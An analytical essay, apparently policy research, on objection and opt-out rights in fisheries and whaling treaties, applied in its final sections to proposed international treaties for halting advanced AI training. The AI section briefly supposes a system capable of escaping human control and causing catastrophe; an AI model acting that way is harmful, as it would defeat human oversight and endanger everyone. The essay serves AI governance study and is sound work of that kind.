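Commercial whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s and more than 10,000 a year in the early 1980s. From 1988 to 1992 there was almost no commercial whaling, and only a few hundred whales a year were caught under research permits. The annual total then rose to nearly 2,000 in the mid-2000s, when Japan's research programmes were at their largest. From 2021 to 2023, Norway, Japan and Iceland together took about 800 to 1,000 whales a year.

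Catches today are therefore at least 90 per cent below those of the years just before the moratorium, despite the objections, the reservation and Japan's departure. The moratorium caused only part of this decline. Catches had already been falling for two decades as whales became scarce and the IWC tightened its limits, and demand for whale products was shrinking, so some fleets would have stopped anyway. But minke whales were still numerous enough to hunt, and Japanese catches fell quickly after 1987 as a direct result of the American threat.

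### Why the refusals had different effects

The objectors' share of the activity does not explain the difference. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union took most of the world's commercial whale catch in the early 1980s, so their objections could have made the moratorium nearly worthless. Russia took only 38 per cent of the deep redfish catch in 2010, and its share later rose to 100 per cent only because everyone else stopped. Between 2010 and 2021 the other fleets cut their annual catch by about 36,500 tonnes, while Russia's hardly changed. That reduced the total catch by almost two-thirds, but what remained was still too high for the stock to recover.

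Neither case shows the chain of objections that we might expect from competition. No other member went back to fishing for redfish while Russia continued, at least up to 2023. By 2020 the others were catching only 2,279 tonnes between them, so they gave up little by stopping. They might have behaved differently if the ban had come in 2010. In whaling, Brazil, Peru, South Korea and Spain never resumed commercial hunts, although Norway did. Iceland and Japan did return, but more than a decade after Norway, and each had wanted to hunt all along. Japan would not have caught the whales that Norway kills in its own waters, so it had less reason to follow Norway than fleets have to follow an objector when they share a stock, as with redfish.

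Outside pressure mattered more than the treaty's own rules. Under its own laws, the United States could take away something Japan valued more than whaling, without waiting for the IWC. The EU had less leverage over Russia's redfish fleet, which could use other ports and sell its catch at home. Even strong pressure had limits. Norway went ahead with whaling in 1993 despite the threat of sanctions under the same American laws, and the sanctions were not imposed. Japan kept whaling under the exemption for research.

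The redfish dispute is at least partly about facts. Better surveys could show whether there are two stocks and how many fish they contain, and the North-East Atlantic commission has promised to review its ban if the scientific advice changes. But Russia has a financial reason to doubt the advice, and fifteen years of surveys have not persuaded it.

The whaling dispute shifted from whether scientists knew enough to set safe catch limits to whether whales should be killed at all. In 1982, supporters of the moratorium argued that scientists knew too little. By the early 1990s the IWC's Scientific Committee had developed a method for calculating cautious limits under uncertainty. Its chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 over the members' failure to act on the committee's work. The members accepted the method in principle in 1994 but never used it to allow commercial whaling. They had not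 agreed on a system of inspection, and many governments had come to oppose killing whales under any limit.

This gave the whaling states a better argument than Russia has. They could say that they had been promised a temporary stop and that the other side had changed the conditions for ending it. They were not necessarily right to hunt, since a majority may decide that whales deserve protection whatever their numbers. But a state that doubts a ban will ever end has a strong reason to refuse it at the start, when the treaty still allows an objection. Norway objected in 1982 and has remained in the IWC as a whaling state.

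## Whether states need a right to opt out

Norway has stayed in the whaling commission for more than forty years while refusing its moratorium. Japan, which had withdrawn its objection, eventually left. The contrast supports the argument that states need opt-outs because some would not join a treaty, or stay in it, if a majority could bind them. Defenders of opt-outs can also argue that a majority adopts stricter limits when dissenters can opt out, and that members object too rarely for the extra fishing to outweigh this gain.

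### Opt-outs as insurance

Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, says a treaty can fail because some of the states that cause a problem never join, or because they join and then disobey. If a majority can bind every member, no member can opt out of a rule, but a state that never agreed to the rule has more reason to break it.

Opt-outs are one response to this difficulty. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares a treaty's adjustment and exit clauses to insurance policies. A government that cannot predict how burdensome a treaty will be is more willing to join if it can reduce its commitments later. But if the clause is too easy to use, states will use it whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners will put less effort into complying themselves. States may also never reach agreement, or may break the rules when the burden grows, if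 the clause is too hard to use.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models this choice. Two governments agree to keep their trade barriers low. Each knows how strongly its own industries are demanding protection now, but not how strongly they will demand it in later years. An escape clause lets a government raise its barriers temporarily, accept an agreed penalty and then return to the agreement in good standing.

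Whether the clause works depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose that protecting an industry is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 10 in a crisis. With a penalty of 5, the government uses the clause only in a crisis. With a penalty of 1, it uses the clause every year and the agreement achieves little. With a penalty of 15, it never uses the clause, and in a crisis it may abandon the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that a clause with a moderate penalty makes agreements easier to reach and helps them last longer. The clause also lowers the stakes of the first negotiation, because the original terms no longer fix each state's gains permanently.

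This is a strong argument for escape clauses, but it does not support the traditional fisheries objection. Under the treaty, a member of the North-East Atlantic commission that objects to a catch limit faces no penalty and owes the other fleets no compensation for the fish it takes. It need not be in a crisis to object, and it can stay outside the measure for as long as the measure lasts. By contrast, a government that used the escape clause in the main world trade agreement had to negotiate compensation with the exporting country or face equivalent retaliation.

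Most treaties also lack an escape clause. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found escape clauses in 19 per cent of a sample of international agreements and withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent. The right to leave may therefore be enough protection for many governments. The comparison with fisheries is imperfect, though, because a treaty under which members vote on new limits every year exposes them to more surprises than one whose duties are all in its text.

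Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that need unanimity. Governments seem to want more protection where others can outvote them, but the study doesn't cover the right to refuse a single decision while remaining a member.

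### Whether states would stay out

Scholars of fisheries law have made a similar argument about membership. Schatz cites Ted McDorman, among others, for the view that treaties include objection procedures to attract fishing states that refuse to be bound by measures they have not consented to. A treaty that kept these states out would have no control over their fleets.

McDorman recognised that the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement weakened this argument, because its parties can no longer stay out of a regional body and fish as they like. Cooperating non-members cannot object, so these states have good reason to join even if the treaty offers no opt-out. States outside the Agreement can still threaten to fish without joining, so the argument still applies to them.

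Every fisheries body in Schatz's comparison that can outvote a government nonetheless gives it some protection, either a right to object or, in the Western and Central Pacific, a right to a review. This shows that governments asked for protection when they negotiated, but not that they would have refused to join without it.

States have joined other organisations that can bind them against their will. Certain amendments to the rules of the International Monetary Fund bind every member once three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, approve them. In 2001 the UN Security Council ordered all 191 UN members to make financing terrorism a crime, taking the main rules from a treaty that only four states had ratified. Helfer considers it highly implausible that a state would leave the UN over such an order, because membership is too valuable.

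#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most useful comparison, because it also limits what each country's industries may do. It requires states to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members can speed up the timetable for a chemical the Protocol already covers by adopting what is called an adjustment. They first seek consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the industrialised countries voting and most of the developing countries voting. The adjustment then binds every member, and none can opt out, yet every UN member state has joined the Protocol.

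The double majority protects groups of states rather than individual ones, because no country can defeat an adjustment alone. If 40 industrialised and 150 developing countries voted, an adjustment would need 127 votes in favour, but 20 industrialised countries could still defeat it by voting no.

The Protocol shows that states will accept the risk of being outvoted. It is weaker evidence of what they do when they are outvoted, because members had adopted every adjustment by consensus by the time Helfer wrote. The power to bind states by vote is also limited, since major new commitments under environmental treaties of this kind still need each state's consent.

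Several features made ozone an easier problem than fishing:

- Chemical companies developed affordable substitutes, so they could stop making the old products and sell new ones. A trawler company that must leave redfish in the sea has no substitute to sell.
- The Protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, which makes staying out costly. A fishing state outside a regional body can still sell its catch unless importing countries refuse it.
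- Developing countries receive money and technology if they join and comply. When Mauritania failed to comply, the other members took away its status as a developing country under the treaty, and with it important benefits.
- The United States threatened to act alone before the negotiations, and its Senate considered barring imports made with the chemicals.

Fishing fleets also compete more directly. If one fleet leaves a tonne of fish in the sea, another can catch it the same season.

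Even the Protocol had trouble with compliance. In the early 1990s, countries of the former Soviet Union could not cut their use of the chemicals on time. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Helfer quotes, argued that leaving would have made them worse off and that the other members would not renegotiate. Breaking the rules may therefore have looked attractive, especially because the treaty specified no penalty.

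An objection at least makes a refusal public. Russia announces its redfish quota, so scientists can include the expected catch in their forecasts and other governments can respond. A state that secretly exceeds a binding limit gives no such warning. But a right to object does not guarantee honest reporting, as the Spanish and Portuguese fleets showed in the Northwest Atlantic in the 1990s.

### Stricter limits with fewer participants

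Another argument for opt-outs, besides their effect on membership, is that a majority that can proceed without dissenters may be able to set a lower limit than all the members would agree to.

Suppose that five fleets each catch 20 units a year, 100 in total. If they must decide by consensus, the most reluctant fleet will accept only a small cut, and they agree on 90, or 18 each. If a majority can decide, it adopts a limit of 60, or 12 each, but any fleet may object and keep catching 20. Each objection therefore adds 8 units to the total:

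| Objectors | Total catch with opt-outs | Compared with 90 under consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 lower |
| 1 | 68 | 22 lower |
| 2 | 76 | 14 lower |
| 3 | 84 | 6 lower |
| 4 | 92 | 2 higher |
| 5 | 100 | 10 higher |

Opt-outs protect the stock better than consensus when up to three fleets object, and worse when four or five do. If all five fleets vote, a two-thirds rule requires four votes in favour, so at most one fleet can have voted against a limit that passes. For four fleets to object, at least three that voted for the limit would have to change their minds. If only fleets that voted against the limit object, opt-outs therefore protect the stock better than consensus would.

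The result is less secure if the fleets differ in size. If one fleet took 80 of the original 100 units of catch and the other four took 5 each, a 40 per cent cut would leave the large fleet with 48 and the others with 3 each. If the large fleet alone objected, the total would rise from 60 to 92. In this example, opt-outs do worse than consensus once the objectors account for more than three-quarters of the original catch, however many of them there are.

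The totals in the table also apply only if objectors do not increase their catch. If each objector raised its catch to 30, two objections would bring the total to 96. In practice, Russia's redfish catch changed little while the other fleets withdrew, but the European Community's reported plaice catch in 1987 was about 28 times its quota.

Consensus may also achieve part of the gain, since willing states can still cut their own catches. The other redfish fleets did so in 2020, after two proposed limits had failed. But a formal limit gives each of them more assurance that the rest will also cut, along with common rules for inspection and reporting.

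According to Schatz, fisheries bodies generally aim for consensus and in most cases vote only to overcome a small number of opponents. The example therefore describes what a majority could do, which may be more than it usually tries to do.

### How often members object

The available counts measure different things:

| Body and period | Measure of use | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest Atlantic, 1985 to 1991 | Objections by the European Community, according to Canada | About 48 |
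| Indian Ocean tuna, before 2023 | Most objections to any one measure | 6 |
| Indian Ocean tuna, 2023 | Objections to the measure on fish-aggregating devices | 11 |
| South Pacific, 2013 to 2023 | Objections by all members | 4 |

The legal scholar Guggisberg writes that states have regularly opted out of measures in the North-East Atlantic fisheries commission and the Atlantic tuna commission, often to escape a total allowable catch, but she gives no numbers. Schatz calls individual objections in the Indian Ocean relatively frequent. Neither gives the number of measures to which members could have objected, so we cannot calculate a rate of objection.

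The use of objections can change quickly. The European Community alone lodged almost seven a year in the Northwest Atlantic, while members lodged four in a decade in the South Pacific. A government deciding whether to accept a treaty with an opt-out cannot assume that its partners will rarely use it.

The number of objections is also a poor measure of the damage. A count gives equal weight to Russia's 2023 objection in the South Pacific, which concerned 0.3 per cent of the binding total, and its refusal of the redfish ban, which left the whole remaining fishery in place. It would be more useful to know how many tonnes objectors caught beyond the shares they had refused.

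#### Limits weakened in advance

An absence of objections would not prove that opt-outs do little harm. Members know before they vote who is likely to object, and they may weaken the limit to prevent an objection.

In the five-fleet example, suppose one fleet threatens to object to the limit of 60 but would accept 75, or 15 each. If the others give in, nobody objects and the fleets catch 75. If the others ignore the threat and only that fleet objects, the total is 68, which is 7 units lower even though there is one more objection on record.

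The others have reasons to give in. Each receives 15 instead of 12, no rival gets 20, and they avoid the risk that one objection will lead to more. But the concession harms the stock more than the objection would have.

The Indian Ocean yellowfin agreement of May 2026 set a total catch limit above the scientific advice and gave Oman extra time, which is consistent with this kind of bargaining. But members also make concessions to win votes, to help poorer countries or because they want more fish themselves. The final text doesn't show how much of the increase came from fear of objections.

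Members may also have nothing to object to. A fleet that cannot catch its full quota loses little by accepting it, and a state that agrees with the scientific advice has no reason to refuse. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare adopted limits with scientific advice before and after a body restricts objections. They could start with the Northwest Atlantic body, which tightened its objection rules in 2017, although changes in the stocks and the voting rule would complicate the comparison.

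### The case for abolishing objections

Michael Lodge and his co-authors argue, in a passage Schatz quotes, that a well-run fisheries body should not let an objector "substitute its unilateral decision for that of the majority". Many scholars and the panels that review these bodies' performance likewise argue that unrestricted objections undermine decision-making. Schatz would phase out both unrestricted objections and the clauses that let a group of objectors cancel a measure for everyone.

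Their argument is strongest where the objector would have obeyed a binding rule. In the five-fleet example, a majority that could bind everyone would hold the catch at 60, and each objection it had to tolerate would take another 8 units from the stock. An objector also gains at the expense of those who comply, because it catches more now and shares in any recovery their restraint produces.

Abolishing objections saves no fish if the dissenting state would respond by leaving the treaty or breaking the rule, because it catches 20 units either way. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how governments behave when they lose a vote. The record supports both sides. Iceland did not object to the whaling moratorium and stopped commercial whaling, but it later left the commission and returned only with a reservation.

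Abolishing the right to object could also have the unintended effect of making states insist on consensus, so that nobody can outvote them. The Western and Central Pacific commission has no objection procedure, and its members require consensus for catch limits and their allocation. Helfer describes a similar pattern in environmental treaties. Very few treaties let a majority adopt changes that take effect without ratification. States usually still have to ratify an amendment that a majority can adopt, and members usually adopt changes by consensus when no ratification is required.

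In the five-fleet example, if one fleet would object, the catch with opt-outs is 68. Abolishing the opt-out reduces the catch to 60 if it works, but raises it to 90 if it leads the members to demand consensus. Abolition therefore lowers the expected catch only if the chance that members demand consensus is below about 27 per cent. With three likely objectors, the catch with opt-outs is 84, and abolition is the better choice unless that chance is 80 per cent or more.

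The case for abolishing the right to object is therefore stronger in a body where objections are common. Unfortunately, members that object often are the least likely to approve an amendment that would remove that right.

### Keeping the right but restricting it

Guggisberg takes a middle position. She argues that all regional fisheries bodies should copy the South Pacific convention, which limits the grounds for objecting, requires objecting states to adopt equivalent measures, and automatically sends objections to a review panel. In her view, the panel also protects weaker states, which would otherwise have to bargain with richer ones on unequal terms.

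These conditions impose the kind of burden that Rosendorff and Milner consider essential. A South Pacific objector normally pays most of the panel's expenses, must defend its figures in public and may have to give up most of what it claimed. The burden is lighter for a state with a good case, whereas in the trade model a government incurs the penalty however good its reasons are.

A strict test of equivalence would also remove most of the extra fishing. If the limit is 60 units and the four other fleets are likely to leave 5 of their 48 uncaught, the objector could take those 5 as well as its own 12. It would have 17 units, close to the 20 it wanted, and the total would still be 60. If the other fleets used their full shares, the objector would get 12.

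The drawback is that this protects states in far fewer cases than a traditional objection does. It covers unfair treatment, but not a fair limit that turns out to be very expensive. That may be enough for a government worried about its share of the catch, but it offers little to one worried about a deep cut for everyone, because any measure equivalent to a lower total catch would also require catching less.

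An objector under the South Pacific procedure can still gain time by starting dispute proceedings, so Guggisberg goes too far in claiming that the procedure ensures measures bind all members. None of the three reviews so far involved enough fish to make a long delay very profitable.

Governments have accepted limits on the right to opt out when joining a new treaty. Russia and China both joined the South Pacific body, although its convention gives members a much weaker right than older conventions do. Existing bodies have found it harder to add such limits, with long delays to the Northwest and North-East Atlantic amendments.

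## What an opt-out would do to an automatic halt on AI training

An automatic halt is a duty, agreed in advance, to stop specified AI training once a defined trigger occurs. Training is the computation that creates an AI model or improves an existing one. As of December 2026, no international agreement imposes such a duty on any state, so the fisheries record can be used only to judge proposals.

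### Where things stand in December 2026

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, neither of which obliges anyone to stop training. China's foreign ministry announced both steps and a further round of talks in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

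Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the US and Chinese governments might set up a system to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive rules. One analyst, Paul Triolo, pointed out that the two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

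In the United States, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page White House accord in the same month. It states their belief that each company "should" adopt internal controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, notes that the word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, observed that the accord does not mention slowing development. A company needs no right to object to such an accord, because it can ignore it without breaking any law.

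### Two proposals for a halt

Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June 2026, goes much further and calls for an international ban on AI vastly more capable than humans. Two texts from 2025 explain in more detail how states might stop training.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be present at the training site.

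An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily work, but either Council member could veto its decisions. The Council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties, which could only make recommendations. These parties would have less protection than an outvoted member of a fisheries body, because they would have no vote.

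The second text, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), proposes a treaty under which national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, set a computation threshold and examine every model above it. If the institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its developer pauses work on it. The proposal lists provisions but is not a full treaty, and it has no voting rule, objection procedure or withdrawal clause.

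Lawyers in any future negotiation would rewrite both texts. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which closely resembles the institute's draft, admits that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law", so some of the gaps described below may be oversights.

### Four points of escape

A state could escape a halt when the members adopt the trigger, when they revise it, when someone has to find that it has been met, or when the state has to stop its own developers. The two proposals treat these steps differently:

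| Step | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the trigger | Fixed in the treaty | Safety institutes decide |
| Revising it | Director-General for 30 days, then US and Chinese consent | Safety institutes decide |
| Finding that it has been met | A count of operations, or a pause order that the US or China can veto | Safety institutes decide |
| Applying the halt | Each state, with Council action by consensus | Each state |

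#### Adopting the trigger

A trigger written into the treaty needs no further vote, so a state that has joined can no longer block it. If the members leave the threshold until later, they may never agree on one. The lowest thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The treaty Scholefield and colleagues propose would leave the choice to the safety institutes. Without a voting rule, though, an institute acting on its government's instructions could delay the decision.

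#### Revising the trigger

The members cannot keep the limit fixed, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit a model that would have needed nine times as many when the limit was set.

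Under the draft, the Director-General can tighten the limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so either the United States or China can end it by not approving it. Relaxing the original limit also takes consensus, so either country can keep the halt in place by vetoing the change. The Antarctic krill fishery had the same combination of a standing cap and a rule that lapsed unless renewed.

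#### Finding that the trigger has been met

A judgment that a training run is dangerous is much easier to dispute than a count of operations, which leaves fairly little room for argument. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Technical Body can order a pause if a permitted training run shows worrying capabilities, but a Council member could protect its own developer by vetoing the order. Although either country can refuse to approve a run before it begins, neither can stop the other's run on its own once both have approved it.

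Inspections have the same weakness. The Council must agree by consensus to a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the inspected state must approve the inspectors. The United States or China could therefore refuse an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting each monitor the other with satellites and intelligence services.

The conditional treaty gives safety institutes the final judgment, but that judgment may be hard to keep independent of the state concerned. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. The American institute would then run those tests on American models, and foreign institutes would have to accept its results.

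The proposal also leaves the burden of proof unclear. In one sentence, the institutes must be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but in the next, states must pause development if the institutes determine that it does. If the institutes cannot decide, training stops under the first sentence and continues under the second. This matters because the science of testing models is immature, and the UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

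#### Applying the halt

At the last step, a government must order its own companies to stop. A traditional objection clause would let it refuse lawfully. Neither text's provisions on training contain such a clause, but a Council member under the institute's draft could achieve much the same result by blocking a finding against itself. The Council decides by consensus and can punish a violation only after determining that one occurred, and the articles on decisions and disputes do not exclude the accused member.

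#### Why all four must be closed

A halt is automatic only if none of these steps needs anyone's fresh consent. A state that wants to keep training needs only one way out and will choose the easiest. If a treaty fixes the trigger and lets independent inspectors determine when it has been met, but allows objections, the state can object and keep training. If the treaty bans objections but requires consensus on the inspectors' finding, the state can withhold its consent instead. Closing three of the four ways out would still stop a government that is unwilling to accept the political damage of using the fourth, but not a determined one.

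The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations comes closest to this standard, because the treaty itself sets both the threshold and the prohibition. The 2025 closure of the krill fishery worked on the same principle.

### When one objector is enough

The total catch determines the effect on a fish stock, and in the five-fleet example one objection still left four-fifths of the planned reduction in place. With AI, the most advanced system may matter more than the total amount of training. If one state builds a system capable enough to escape human control and cause a global catastrophe, the other four states' restraint does not protect against it.

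Suppose that the largest training runs in five states measure 10, 9, 8, 5 and 4 units. Without a halt, each state's largest run would be four times as large after a year. With a halt that everyone obeys, the sizes stay where they are. The table shows how much of the benefit remains if one state objects, measured first by the largest run anywhere and then by the sum of the five:

| Objector's run today | Largest run after a year | Benefit left, by largest run | Benefit left, by total |
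|---|---|---|---|
| No objector | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 40 | 0% | 72% |
| 9 | 36 | 13% | 75% |
| 8 | 32 | 27% | 78% |
| 5 | 20 | 67% | 86% |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 89% |

If the largest run determines the danger, an objection by any of the three leading states removes more than 70 per cent of the halt's benefit. An objection by one of the two weaker states does much less harm, at least in the first year. Which states object therefore matters far more than how many do.

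Computing capacity is even more concentrated than in this example. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. By these estimates, a Chinese objection would reduce a halt of several years to a delay of about six months before someone passed the current frontier. However, the estimates cover the time needed to catch up, not the time any state would need to build something dangerous.

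The example probably overstates what a lone objector would achieve. Developers learn from each other's published methods, so the objector might progress more slowly once the others had stopped. It would also have less reason to hurry. But engineers and chips could move to the one country where large training runs remained legal, much as fishing vessels can reflag to a state with looser rules.

Smaller AI systems can also be dangerous. Criminals can misuse ordinary models, and the number of models in use affects how often something goes wrong. Those risks depend on the total number of models, so a halt would still be worth having if one state objected. The case against opt-outs is strongest for a treaty meant mainly to prevent the first superintelligent system.

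### A review that lasts longer than a doubling

The South Pacific panel issued its 2023 findings 134 days after members adopted the catch limit. A delay that long could matter much more in AI, where a common measure of capability has recently doubled about every four months.

The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It estimates the length of task that a model completes with 50 per cent success, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80 per cent success.

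The following figures show how much the measure would grow during three waiting periods if the trend continued. They are the thirty days of the Director-General's emergency power, the South Pacific panel's 134 days, and the nine months that the whole South Pacific process could take:

| Doubling time | 30 days | 134 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.3 times | 2.8 times | 8.4 times |
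| Four months | 1.2 times | 2.1 times | 4.8 times |
| 196 days | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

A model that completes tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the newest models had reached. The trends describe an industry working at full speed, so they may not hold for one objector after everyone else has stopped. But even on the slowest of the three trends, the measure grows by more than half in the time the panel took.

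A slow review does this damage only if the objector may keep training during the review. The damage is also harder to undo than that of overfishing. A fisheries body can deduct an excess catch from a later quota, and the stock may recover. An AI model remains usable after its training ends, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before developers train dangerous systems, partly because governments would otherwise also have to control how people use them.

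### What could be equivalent to a halt

If the South Pacific test of equivalence applied to a training halt, an objector's own rule would have to prevent the development of more capable systems as reliably as stopping training does.

A state might offer to train under foreign supervision, to pass safety tests before releasing the model, or to keep the model off the market. Each would reduce some risks, but none would be equivalent to a halt if the treaty aims to prevent the system from existing, because the system would exist at the end of the training run. A promise to finish the current run and then stop would fail for the same reason. As with the redfish ban, the objector could meet the equivalence requirement only by stopping.

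A state could also argue that its particular model is harmless. Scher and colleagues provide for this by letting the Technical Body authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, subject to the Council's veto. Such an exception is safer than an objection because the state must obtain permission before it trains. Letting the developer train first and argue for equivalence later would be a mistake.

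Other proposals would let an international laboratory train models above the threshold, so a state could offer to move its work there instead of stopping it. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for such a laboratory. If the members allowed one, an objecting state could claim that its own closely supervised programme deserved the same treatment.

#### Who could claim discrimination

Under a clause like the South Pacific one, a state could object that a halt discriminates against it. A uniform limit on training applies to every state but stops only those with developers near the limit. The United States could argue that it bears most of the burden because it has most of the world's computing capacity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement.

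This claim is weaker than it looks, because a rule against dangerous training has to apply to those who are able to do it, just as a speed limit burdens the owners of fast cars more than others. The South Pacific panel of 2023 could not assess a uniform cut because the members had not explained it. If the negotiators of a training halt recorded why they chose a threshold, a panel would be better able to assess it.

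States that are behind in AI development might have a stronger argument. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the draft would let people keep using them. A country without such a model could not train one while the ban lasted. Russia won its discrimination claim in 2013 partly because the members had left it with no share in a fishery that others could still use. A halt treaty could weaken this complaint by guaranteeing every member access to existing models.

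Countries outside the Council could also object to having American and Chinese inspectors decide on their medium-sized training runs. That arrangement discriminates in form, so its defenders would have to argue that no treaty can work without those two countries.

An emergency halt would also invite a claim of procedural discrimination. In 2023 the South Pacific panel faulted members for hurried talks, and a Director-General who lowered a training limit overnight would consult even less. A treaty with a discrimination clause should therefore state that urgency justifies acting first and consulting afterwards, as the 2013 panel accepted for the depleted jack mackerel.

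### Whether rivals would resume training

In the Irminger Sea the other fleets stayed away while Russia fished, but by then they had little catch left to lose. A leading AI state would lose much more by waiting while another state trained. In the example above, if only the state whose largest run measures 9 units kept growing, it would pass the leader's 10 in about four weeks. The leader would therefore have a strong reason to object too, and then so would the third state.

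In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The government of a leading state might also make its restraint depend on its rivals.

The parallel is limited because Anthropic had made its pledge alone, so pausing would have given its competitors time without requiring anything from them. A treaty would bind the competitors too, and inspectors could check whether they had stopped. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of new models and for regulating all American frontier companies. According to Nautilus, the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed with him. These statements are consistent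 with the companies being willing to stop if everyone must. OpenAI also decided that month not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, so companies do sometimes hold back on their own.

Giving members extra time to object after a first objection, as fisheries organisations do, would be dangerous here because it would invite the others to leave the halt one after another. Yet a government may refuse to join if it must stay halted while a rival trains. As a compromise, members could cancel the halt for everyone once objectors hold a set share of the world's computing capacity. The Indian Ocean's yellowfin resolution has a similar rule, with the threshold set at 15 per cent of the catch. On The Korea Times' figures, the United States or China could then cancel the halt alone, while the European Union could not. This rule would accurately reflect who can make a halt work, but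 it would again give both countries a veto.

### Remedies

#### A trigger fixed in advance

States could write the trigger into the treaty and accept it by ratifying. They would then have to deal with the fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. One solution is a schedule that lowers the limit each year without a vote. A limit of 10²⁴ operations that fell by two-thirds each year would be about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two.

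A schedule cannot account for sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The schedule would also reach 10²² operations after little more than four years. Sixteen high-end chips can perform that many in about a week, so inspectors would have far more places to watch. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient methods.

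#### Reverse consensus for urgent changes

An emergency reduction could stay in force unless every Council member agreed to cancel it. Under this form of reverse consensus, neither the United States nor China could end the reduction by refusing to renew it. A state could keep an unnecessarily strict limit on its rival, but only by accepting the same limit itself.

The members would also have to make sure that the office that makes the change stays filled. In the draft, the Council appoints the Director-General for four years by consensus, so either member could leave the post empty by blocking an appointment. The United States disabled the WTO's appeals body this way. The treaty could prevent this by keeping the incumbent in office until a successor takes over.

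#### Objections that do not suspend the halt

A treaty could let a state challenge a halt but require it to stop training while a panel considers the case. The South Pacific rule for emergency measures comes close, but its 90-day wait would be too slow for AI, where a halt would have to take effect at once.

This rule could be unfair to a state that turned out to be right, because its companies would lose revenue and time. But the state would not fall behind if everyone else had stopped too, whereas a fleet that waits in port while others fish may find the quota gone when it returns. This depends on inspection, since a state that suspects secret training elsewhere will not believe its position is safe.

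This remedy would do the most to make a right of challenge compatible with a halt, because states could still have serious complaints heard but would no longer benefit from bringing weak ones.

#### Faster review

Scher and colleagues give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled the procedure, allows up to ten days. Scher and colleagues set no deadline for the Council's finding, so a disagreement could continue long after the state has replied.

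A panel could probably check quickly whether a training run exceeded a set number of operations if inspectors had access to the chips and records. Deciding whether a model is dangerous would take longer and might produce no clear answer. Fast review therefore works better for a computation limit than for a judgment about risk, although risk is closer to what governments care about.

#### Penalties in the chip supply

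A halt treaty could cut off an objector's supply of AI chips. Manufacturers in Taiwan make most of these chips, so a few governments could impose this penalty. Under the institute's draft, members apply export controls to states outside the agreement, and the Council can require a violator to give up hardware.

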